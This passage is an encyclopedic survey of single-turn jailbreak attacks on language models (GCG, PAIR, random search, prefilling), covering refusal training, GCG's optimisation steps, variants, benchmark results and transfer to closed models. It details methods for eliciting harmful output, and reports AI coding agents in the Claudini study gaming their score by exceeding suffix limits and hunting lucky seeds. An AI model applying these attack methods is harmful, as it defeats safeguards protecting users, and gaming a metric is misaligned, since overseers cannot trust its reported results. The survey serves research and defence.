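# Classic single-turn jailbreak attacks on language models (GCG, PAIR, random search) and the early defences against them

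## Language models, refusals and what a single-turn jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A single-turn jailbreak does so in one message. ChatGPT users wrote the early ones by hand, from late 2022. In 2023 and 2024, three research groups published methods that find them automatically. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) adds a string of tokens after the request, choosing them with the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) has a second language model write and revise prompts. Random search makes small random changes to a string and keeps the ones that help. Defences followed quickly, most of them simple: filters for odd-looking text, programs that reword or scramble the prompt, reminders in the model's standing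 instructions, and a model call that checks the answer.

### Tokens and the chat format

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer of $L$ tokens is the product of the single steps:

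$$p(x_{n+1:n+L} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on all the text before it, including the part of the answer the model has already written. Researchers usually work with the log-probability, the logarithm of a token's probability, because sums are easier to handle than products of tiny numbers.

A chatbot is the same next-token predictor with some formatting around it. The format OpenAI (2025) published for its open-weight gpt-oss models is a fair example. Special tokens mark where each message begins (token 200006) and ends (token 200007), and a header gives the message a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to them in that order. In this format, the developer message contains the operator's standing instructions, which most people call the system prompt. A marker after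 the user's message opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

The user controls only the text in the user's slot. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that this makes an attack considerably harder, because the chat software always adds the last tokens before the answer. Earlier work on steering models with odd inputs had assumed that the attacker could write right up to the start of the output.

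### How training teaches a model to refuse

A model fresh from pretraining has learned to continue text of all kinds, harmful text included. Developers then fine-tune it on pairs of prompts $x$ and good answers $y$, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The loss falls as the model gives higher probability to each token of the example answer. If some of the prompts are harmful and their example answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. Not many are needed: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the examples and the model then answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

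Larger developers add further stages. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three that Meta used for its chat models. Meta first fine-tuned the models on adversarial prompts paired with safe example answers. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly. For this stage, Meta used a reward model specific to safety. Finally, it generated answers with a safety instruction in front of the prompt and trained the model to give the same answers without the instruction. GCG, PAIR and random search were all tested on the resulting models, which were among the harder targets.

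A model trained this way can answer or refuse the same request depending on its wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnics in two ways. The model answered the neutral version in full but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore changed the reward to $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ is the answer's helpfulness and $s$ its safety, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer then gets zero reward, however innocent the question looked. Safety improved on ambiguous requests and stayed about the same on openly malicious ones. The main test used some 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, so the results are better evidence about ordinary phrasing than about optimised attacks.

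Researchers also haven't settled which kind of training is best. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. None of the methods spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal open to small corrections.

### Why the first words matter

Refusals tend to begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing a model to start its answers this way can reproduce most of the effect of safety training. The base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers forced its answers to begin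 with a stock refusal phrase, that share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

Conversely, when Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to the safety-trained models, the rate of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied part grew. They also compared the next-token probabilities of the safety-trained and base models along harmful answers, and found large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that.

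Their explanation is that training rarely includes responses that begin by helping and then refuse. People don't write example answers like that. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could be penalised. So the model's predictions for later tokens stay roughly as they were after pretraining.

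These were 2023 and 2024 models, but later models have the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that 25 supplied tokens cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% in the models they tested without added defences, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but with 100 supplied tokens it refused less than a quarter of the time. In the broadest test so far, *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) covered 50 open-weight models from six providers and got harmful answers from every one. Its headline figures count an attack on a request as successful if any of 115 supplied openings works, which favours the attacker. But for most of the large recent models, the best single type of opening alone succeeded on more than 90% of requests. *ShallowDefend* (October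 2026) still starts from the premise that safety training is shallow.

A model forced to begin its answer with a compliant opening seems to carry on mostly through ordinary next-token prediction, because text that starts as a helpful answer usually continues as one. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found little evidence that the opening hides the harm from the model or switches off a safety mechanism. Forcing a compliant opening on Qwen2.5-1.5B cut refusals from 100 in 100 to 3. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state at the end of the prompt still rated those requests as harmful, though this was inevitable because the model processes the prompt before the forced words. When Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from drawing on the forced opening, harmful continuations fell sharply. They also fell in a base model with no safety training to switch off, from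 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere changed nothing. The models were small, mainly 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, though the basic effect also appeared at 14 billion.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the opening of its response themselves, which is called prefilling. Some companies also offered prefilling as a convenience, and Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for getting clean data formats. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept it, according to Agno's developer-tool changelog *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

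In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the assistant's reply, so it is not strictly a single-turn jailbreak. A single-turn attacker can write only the user's message and has to get the model to produce the same opening itself. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which searches for a string that maximises the probability of an affirmative first sentence and relies on the model to continue from there.

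### A jailbreak as a search problem

Call the harmful request $G$ and the target model $T$. The attacker wants to

$$\text{find } P \ \text{ such that } \ \mathrm{JUDGE}(R, G) = 1, \quad \text{where } R \sim q_T(P)$$

Here $P$ is the attacker's prompt, and $R$ is an answer sampled from $q_T(P)$, the target's probability distribution over possible answers. The judge is the rule, model or person that decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack produces a response that the judge counts as harmful compliance.

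*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PAIR, and *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), the random-search paper, both state the problem in nearly this form. Setting $P = G$ fails because the target refuses. The definition must still include $G$ separately, because $P$ can be very different from it. If a prompt makes the model agree and then tell a joke, it has avoided a refusal but has not achieved $G$.

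"Single-turn" describes only the final $P$, which can take an enormous number of trials to find. In PAIR, the attacking model keeps a record of every failed attempt, but each new prompt goes to the target in a fresh conversation. A company that monitors traffic to its own servers might notice the search, but a defender who sees only the final message would not. The company can't see the search if the attacker runs it on a private copy of an open-weight model.

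How many trials an attack needs depends largely on what the attacker can read from the target.

| Attack | What it needs from the target | Trials per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights and gradients | About 256,000, in Chao and colleagues' runs |
| Random search | Log-probabilities of answer tokens | Up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts |
| PAIR | Text of the answer | At most 90 |

White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which may include log-probabilities as well as text, depending on the company's interface. With log-probabilities, an attacker can detect progress that doesn't show in the text. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability that the target's answer starts with "Sure" from 0.0001 to 0.01. An attacker who sees only the text will almost certainly get a refusal both times and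 learn nothing, but one who sees log-probabilities will notice the rise from −9.2 to −4.6 and keep the change. Without log-probabilities, PAIR relies on a language model to read each refusal and revise the prompt, which is also why it needs so few trials.

When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran their tests, attackers had full access to Meta's Llama models, could get log-probabilities from OpenAI's GPT models, and could get only text from Anthropic's Claude models. The level of access limits where an attacker can search for a jailbreak string, but a string found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one.

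### What came before

The first jailbreaks relied on fiction. The best known, DAN, is a long prompt that tells ChatGPT to play a character who ignores the rules. Websites collected such prompts and let visitors vote on them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) was the first systematic study of why jailbreaks work, and it proposed two failure modes.

The first is called competing objectives. A chat model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. One of the study's attacks asks the model to begin its answer with a given agreeable phrase. Training rewards following that harmless instruction, and a refusal is unlikely to come after such a phrase. On 32 harmful requests, the attack worked on GPT-4 22% of the time. It worked only 6% of the time when the phrase was replaced with "Hello!", so the choice of words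 mattered, as the hypothesis predicts.

Mismatched generalisation means that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. GPT-4 had learned Base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in that form. Encoding the request and asking for an encoded answer succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. It nearly always failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because that model could not read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem and might well create new versions of it.

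The strongest combination of simple tricks did better still, succeeding on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, including one that worked on GPT-4 75% of the time, but was still vulnerable to other attacks. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play.

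This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Wei and colleagues could not look inside GPT-4 or Claude and acknowledged that they had confirmed it only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two modes a prominent hypothesis about something researchers understand poorly. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) was still testing the second mode, by combining tricks that a model resists when each is used alone.

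Hand-written prompts also had practical limits. They took ingenuity to write, and once they were public, developers could train models against them. Chao and colleagues later tested ten of the most successful templates from one sharing site. On average, these worked 56% of the time on the open model Vicuna-13B, 20% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 3% on the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and never on Llama-2-7B-Chat or the two Claude models in the test.

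Early attempts to find jailbreaks by automatic search failed. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried two existing text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, giving them 30 free tokens to make the model produce a short toxic phrase. The best success rate was 8%. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the optimisers were weak, the team tested the optimisers on an older model, GPT-2, using puzzles whose solutions they had already found by brute force. ARCA solved 11% of the puzzles and GBDA 3%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed on more than two thirds. Because the optimisers missed solutions that were known to exist, their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was safe. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better optimiser would break text-only models as well, and Zou and colleagues published one in July 2023.

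## GCG: searching for a suffix with gradients

GCG's suffix has a fixed length, 20 tokens in the original experiments. The search usually starts from filler, such as a row of exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that each part of the method had close precedents, and attributed the method's success to how they combined the parts.

### The target opening

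The affirmative opening that GCG aims for also repeats the request. For a request that asks for instructions for X, the phrase would be "Sure, here are instructions for X". The loss is the negative log-probability of that phrase:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is every token before the model's response, including the system prompt and the chat markers, and $x^\star$ is the target phrase, $H$ tokens long. The attacker can change only the tokens of the adversarial suffix. A loss of 2.3 means the model would open with the phrase about 10% of the time.

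Zou and colleagues saw two problems with targeting a complete harmful answer. A request has many possible answers, and the model may assign a lower probability to the one the attacker wrote than to others. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that works on many.

They also considered targeting only the first token, which had often been enough in Carlini and colleagues' attacks on models that read images as well as text. This is risky in text-only attacks, because a suffix could make "Sure" very likely by changing the subject. Repeating the request in the target phrase guards against that.

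The phrase is still only a proxy for compliance, because a model can agree in its first sentence and then refuse. This weakness motivated several later methods.

### One step of the search

Gradient descent adjusts numbers in small steps, which is impossible with tokens because they are discrete. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens.

The model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, all of them 0 except for a single 1 that marks the token present. The gradient of the loss with respect to this vector has an entry $g_{i,v}$ for every token $v$ that could stand at position $i$. Each entry estimates how the loss would respond to a little more of $v$ at that position. Stretching the estimate to a full swap gives

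$$\mathcal{L}(\text{after the swap}) \approx \mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) + g_{i,v} - g_{i,x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the current token. The last term is the same for every replacement at position $i$, so the tokens with the most negative $g_{i,v}$ look best there. One step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once to get the gradient at every suffix position.
2. At each position, keep the $k$ tokens with the most negative entries.
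3. Build $B$ candidates. For each, pick a position at random, then a token at random from that position's shortlist, and swap it in.
4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new suffix.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the two-token suffix is currently "lamp river", with a loss of 2.30. With $k = 2$, the shortlist holds four swaps, and with $B = 3$, GCG tests three of them.

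| Swap | Loss estimated from the gradient | True loss | Probability of the target phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp → stone | 1.40 | 2.60 | 7% |
| lamp → paper | 1.80 | 2.12 | 12% |
| river → green | 1.60 | not drawn | – |
| river → seven | 2.10 | 1.61 | 20% |

The gradient ranks "stone" first, but using it makes the target phrase less likely than before. "Seven" ranked last of the four, yet it doubles the phrase's probability, so GCG adopts it and computes new gradients for "lamp seven". "Green" might have been better still, but the random draw didn't include it.

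The gradient estimate is inaccurate because it holds only for tiny changes, and a swap is a large one. One entry drops from 1 to 0, another rises from 0 to 1, and the network's response in between is far from linear. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) called the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation" of the resulting loss. This inaccuracy makes step 4 necessary. GCG also compares the candidates only with one another, not with the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

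In the original experiments, $k$ was 256, $B$ was 512 and the search ran for 500 steps. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix allows about 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120 and tests 512 of them at each step. Over 500 steps it tests 256,000 candidates, out of about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes.

Step 4 takes nearly all the time because it needs 512 forward passes, while the shortlist needs one forward and one backward pass. Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds per iteration for Llama-2-7B-Chat on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, 500 iterations for a single request take about 77 minutes.

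### AutoPrompt and the continuous methods

GCG most closely resembles AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for finding prompts automatically. Both use gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, then check the true loss. But AutoPrompt picks one position first and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its tests over the whole suffix. With $k$ at 256, an AutoPrompt step can test at most 256 swaps, and it achieves little if the chosen position already holds a good token. Zou and colleagues described GCG's change as seemingly minor but its effect as surprisingly large.

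They also compared GCG with PEZ and with GBDA, one of the two optimisers that had failed for Carlini and colleagues. GCG swaps tokens, whereas these methods give each position an adjustable blend of tokens, improve the blend by gradient descent, and then convert it to real tokens. The conversion is their weakness, because a blend may work well even when no single token near it does.

### One suffix for many requests

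The algorithm above finds a suffix for one request. A universal suffix has to work on many, including requests that the attacker has not thought of yet. To find one, Zou and colleagues gave each of 25 training requests its own target phrase and minimised the sum of the losses:

$$\min_{s}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m_c} \mathcal{L}_j\big(x^{(j)} \,\Vert\, s\big)$$

Here $s$ is the shared suffix, $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th request, and the double bar denotes concatenation. The search clips each request's gradient to unit length, sums the gradients to make the shortlist, and then chooses the candidate with the lowest summed loss.

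The number of requests the search uses, $m_c$, starts at 1. The search adds the second request only when the suffix works on the first, and so on. This gave better results than optimising for all 25 from the start. Each step needs more computation as requests are added, so testing 512 candidates on all 25 takes 12,800 evaluations. The sum can also include losses from several models, which is simplest when they share a tokeniser. Zou and colleagues used this method to make the suffixes they tried on closed models.

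### Results on open models

Zou and colleagues wrote AdvBench, a benchmark in two parts. The first has 500 harmful strings of 3 to 44 tokens, which the model must reproduce exactly. In these tests, the optimised tokens make up the whole user message. The second has 500 harmful behaviours, written as requests. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, which sometimes required human judgement. The single-request tests used the first 100 items of each part. They tested the universal suffixes on 100 behaviours not used in the search. They ran AutoPrompt with the same settings as GCG. For PEZ and GBDA, they ran 16 attempts in parallel and kept the best.

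| Model and test | GBDA | PEZ | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, exact strings | 0% | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B, single behaviours | 4% | 11% | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B, universal suffix, held-out behaviours | 6% | 3% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | 0% | 0% | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, single behaviours | 0% | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, universal suffix, held-out behaviours | 0% | 1% | 35% | 84% |

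Vicuna is an easy target, and AutoPrompt elicits harmful behaviours from it about as well as GCG does. GCG does better on Llama-2 and at eliciting exact strings. The string results are the clearest evidence that GCG is the better optimiser, because checking for an exact match doesn't require anyone to judge the answer.

Surprisingly, a universal suffix worked on 84% of requests not used to find it on Llama-2, while suffixes made for a single request worked on 56%. This may be partly because the universal search uses far more computation. A suffix that must produce 25 different openings may also be less likely to exploit a quirk that makes the model produce one phrase and then no answer. Both explanations are guesses. Results for GCG on Llama-2 also vary a lot between studies, so a claimed improvement is most meaningful when the same team measured both methods.

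### Faster steps and better candidates

Step 4 is the obvious place to save time. In Zhao and colleagues' method, probe sampling, a much smaller draft model (GPT-2 in their main tests) scores all 512 candidates, while the target model scores only a small random sample. The method computes a score $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, for how closely the two models agree in ranking that sample. The target model then checks the draft model's best $(1-\alpha)B/R$ candidates, where $R$ is a fixed reduction factor, so it checks more candidates when the two models disagree. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $R = 8$, for example, it checks 32 of the 512.

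On Llama-2-7B-Chat, probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds. Adding simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse suffix to avoid getting stuck, cut it to 1.6 seconds, 5.6 times faster than GCG. The success rate rose from 69% to 81% with probe sampling alone and to 74% with both, though Zhao and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They suggest that noise from the draft model helps a greedy search escape dead ends.

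*Mask-GCG* (2025) learns which suffix tokens have little effect and removes them, which leaves fewer positions to search. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) saves computation by predicting the gradient from the model's internal state instead of running a backward pass. A bad prediction does limited harm because the attack still uses the true loss to choose among candidate swaps. But a backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient accounts for less than 1% of the arithmetic in a step with 512 candidates. Skipping the backward pass can therefore matter only when an attacker tests far fewer candidates.

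Other methods lift GCG's limit of one swap per step. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) ranks the single swaps by loss, then combines the top two, the top three, and so on. It tests these merged suffixes alongside the single swaps and keeps whichever suffix has the lowest loss. In the toy example, the search would also have tried "paper seven". *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) avoids those extra tests. Its method, MAGIC, uses the gradient to find positions worth changing and changes about $\sqrt{j}$ of them at once, where $j$ is the number of positions that qualify.

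Jia and colleagues also found that the starting point matters. They first make a suffix for an easy request, then start the search on harder requests from that suffix. Together with a new target phrase, these changes raised the success rate to nearly 100% on four open models, tested on 50 AdvBench requests. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) chooses starting points differently, by running many short searches and selecting which of the resulting suffixes to continue. It also lists AmpleGCG, which trains a model on successful suffixes to write new ones.

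### Replacing the fixed phrase

These methods reach a low loss sooner, but a low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Jia and colleagues therefore lengthened the target phrase so that the model also describes its own output as harmful before it starts on the request. They argue that "Sure" alone does too little to make the model continue.

Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, kept a target phrase but changed how much each of its tokens counts. GCG weights them equally. Wang and Qi give more weight to tokens with a high loss, using

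$$w_i = \frac{e^{L_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\alpha}}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on token $i$ and $\alpha$ controls how uneven the weights are. The tokens that the model finds least likely turn out to be mostly about format, such as "Sure" and "Step". Words copied from the request are easy to predict and would otherwise soak up effort. Because format words suit almost any request, a suffix built on a single request also carries over better to others. A second term in the loss penalises the word "I", since most refusals contain it. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, success rose from 66.0% with GCG to 99.5%, and the average search shrank from 534 rounds to 41.

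The most thorough change dispenses with the phrase as the goal. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which GCG raised the probability of the target phrase above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, a Google model, and the model then completed the answer harmlessly. They proposed to maximise the expected harmfulness of whatever the model actually says:

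$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})}\big[\mathrm{Reward}(y)\big]$$

The reward is a judge model's score between 0 and 1 for the answer $y$. Averaging over all possible answers is infeasible, so the search uses up to four at each step: the usual affirmative opening, one randomly sampled answer, the answer the model gives when it always picks the likeliest next token, and the likeliest harmful answer found so far. It compares each answer's reward with the average of the others, then makes the above-average answers more probable and the rest less probable. For example, if three answers had rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first would get a weight of +0.8 and the others −0.4 each. This method of estimating the gradient, called REINFORCE, is standard in reinforcement learning.

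Geisler and colleagues left the rest of GCG nearly unchanged and tested it on 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that comes with its own judge model. The success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. It also rose from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers, which is extra training meant to derail harmful answers, so testing that defence with ordinary GCG alone would greatly overstate its strength.

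The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so the search could have found answers that the judge rated as harmful but that weren't. Geisler and colleagues looked through randomly chosen answers and saw no systematic problem. They also applied the new objective to another attack, using different judges for the search and the scoring. The gain on Llama 3 8B was smaller there, from 57% to 69%, but the two attacks differ in other ways, so this doesn't show how much of the larger gain is due to the shared judge.

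In the same study, Geisler and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes by replacing the gradient shortlist with random swaps on 50 requests to Llama 3 8B. Random swaps did worst under every objective, so the gradient does help. But random swaps with the new objective still beat standard GCG by a wide margin, so for jailbreaking, the objective seems to matter more than how the search finds its candidates.

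### Comparisons under equal conditions

Each of these methods beat GCG in its own paper, often on different requests and with different judges. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tested five attacks on the same 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models, using one judge and giving every model Llama-2's safety-minded system prompt. GCG succeeded 28% of the time on average, but only 9% on Llama 3 8B and 10% on Llama 3.1 8B. Random search averaged 89% and PAIR 13%. The researchers counted the computation each attack used, but the attacks kept their own stopping rules, so the amounts differed.

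GCG's measured success rate can depend more on the experimental set-up than on the size of the search. Boreiko and colleagues' GCG succeeded on 1% of requests to Llama-3.2-1B. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, reached 39.9% on the same model with 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the original search. They used different requests and a different judge, GPT-4o.

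In tests by Tan and colleagues, GCG with the same small search succeeded on 62.6% of requests to Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.0% of requests to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They concluded that larger models resist GCG better, but they tested only three models, from three companies and all trained differently, which is too few to establish that. The low figure for gpt-oss may also partly reflect how little searching they were able to do. Their own variant of GCG, which adds annealing, made no clear difference to the success rate when GPT-4o judged the answers.

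*Claudini* (2026) is the best source for comparing the optimisers alone. It tested more than 30 published methods on the same task with the same computation limit. Each method had to make a model output 10 randomly chosen tokens, using only a 15-token input. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so the result depends only on how well the method searches. The limit was $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations per attempt, or about one 500-step GCG run on a 7-billion-parameter model, going by Zhao and colleagues' measurements.

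| Optimiser | Average loss over five models (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| PEZ | 11.2 |
| GBDA | 11.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 9.2 |
| GCG | 4.4 |
| Probe sampling | 4.1 |
| Jia and colleagues' merged swaps | 3.9 |
| GCG, tuned settings | 3.3 |
| Best published method, original settings | 3.2 |
| Best published method, tuned settings | 2.5 |
| Best method designed by an AI agent | 1.9 |

The ranking that Zou and colleagues found in 2023 still holds, with GCG far ahead of AutoPrompt, and AutoPrompt ahead of PEZ and GBDA. Progress since then looks more modest. With their original settings, only seven entries beat GCG, and two of those were versions of the same method. MAGIC and *Mask-GCG* did worse than GCG, at 5.2 and 5.6. When the researchers tuned GCG's settings with 100 automatic trials, it matched the best of its untuned successors. If a paper compares a carefully tuned new method with untuned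 GCG, any improvement could easily come from the tuning rather than the new method.

This ranking compares only search methods, and a good jailbreak needs more than search. *Claudini* removed everything specific to jailbreaking, including target phrases and judges. Geisler and colleagues' method came near the bottom because a count of matching tokens had replaced the judge it relies on. Random search also did badly, at 12.3. It was by far the strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' test, but there it had a hand-written prompt template around the request, which *Claudini* left out.

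### Optimisers designed by AI agents

The last row of the table comes from an experiment in automated research. *Claudini* gave Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent, the code and results of the published methods and told it to find a better method. In each of about 100 rounds, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new optimiser to search for suffixes, ran it and checked its score.

One series of runs targeted gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI safety model that labels messages safe or unsafe. The attack succeeded if the model labelled a harmful request safe. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method succeeded 47.5% of the time and the agent's best optimiser 80%. A separate run of the agent produced a method that succeeded 75% of the time according to the paper's main results but 40% according to its appendix, so the 80% figure is safer to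 cite.

The 80% optimiser is recognisably GCG. It uses the same gradient shortlist but also merges up to seven swaps at a time, in the style of Jia and colleagues. After the first tenth of the budget, it returns at regular intervals to the best suffix so far, replaces a few tokens at random and searches from there. The number of random replacements falls from five to one as the budget is used up.

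In the random-token task, the agent settled on a different approach. Its best optimisers adjust blends of tokens, as PEZ and GBDA do, but gradually force each blend towards a single token. Another agent, running on the model Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same combination. This suggests that the continuous approach can work, even though it scored almost nothing in 2023. The optimisers also worked on an unseen task. On a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained to ignore instructions planted in documents, the best of them made the model follow the planted instruction every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best tuned published method.

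Most of the agents' gains came from combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when a search stalls. The methods they started with mattered a great deal. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library of methods. *Claudini* treats these results as a lower bound on what agents can do, because an agent had to run a complete attack before it could learn anything from an idea.

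The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began to lengthen the suffix beyond the limit, look for random seeds that happened to score well and start each search from the previous winner. The score it was optimising improved sharply, but performance on unseen requests did not. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that, because the input was longer than the target, it could start with the target tokens already in the input, which the researchers prohibited.

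The two agent-designed optimisers with the best overall average got their lead from four of the five models. On the fifth, Llama-2-7B, they scored 4.2 and 4.5, which was no better than unmodified GCG at 4.15 and worse than GCG with tuned settings at 3.05.

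## Why suffixes found on one model work on others

Because GCG needs a model's weights, an attacker targeting a closed model has to search for a suffix on an open one and hope that it works there too. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. In 2023, suffixes seemed to transfer widely, but later tests found that they transferred well to GPT-3.5 and a few open models, and poorly to most others.

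### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes. They optimised two of them on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together, using different random seeds. For the third, they added two models from Guanaco, another family of open chat models. They then tested all three suffixes on 388 requests that the searches had not used.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
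|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| An instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the three, or the joined one | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

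These figures come from the paper's table of transfer results. They differ from some in its text, where one passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and another gives up to 84% for the two models.

In the last row, a request counts as broken if any of four attempts works, so the rates overstate what one suffix can do. Zou and colleagues allowed even more attempts on PaLM-2, a Google model, sampling eight answers to each prompt and counting a success if any of them worked. Joining the suffixes raised the success rate a great deal on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the long input and asked for clarification.

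Longer optimisation eventually reduced transfer. In the first half of the search on four models, the loss fell steeply and success on closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and success on closed models declined. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of overfitting to the source models. Early in a search, there are probably many token swaps that push chat models in general towards agreeing. Once those run out, the swaps that still lower the loss are more likely to exploit quirks of the four source models, and they may displace tokens that worked more widely.

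### Attempts to repeat it

When Chao and colleagues tested transfer in 2024 for their paper on PAIR, suffixes from Vicuna-13B worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 4% on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They never worked on Llama-2-7B-Chat or the two Claude models tested.

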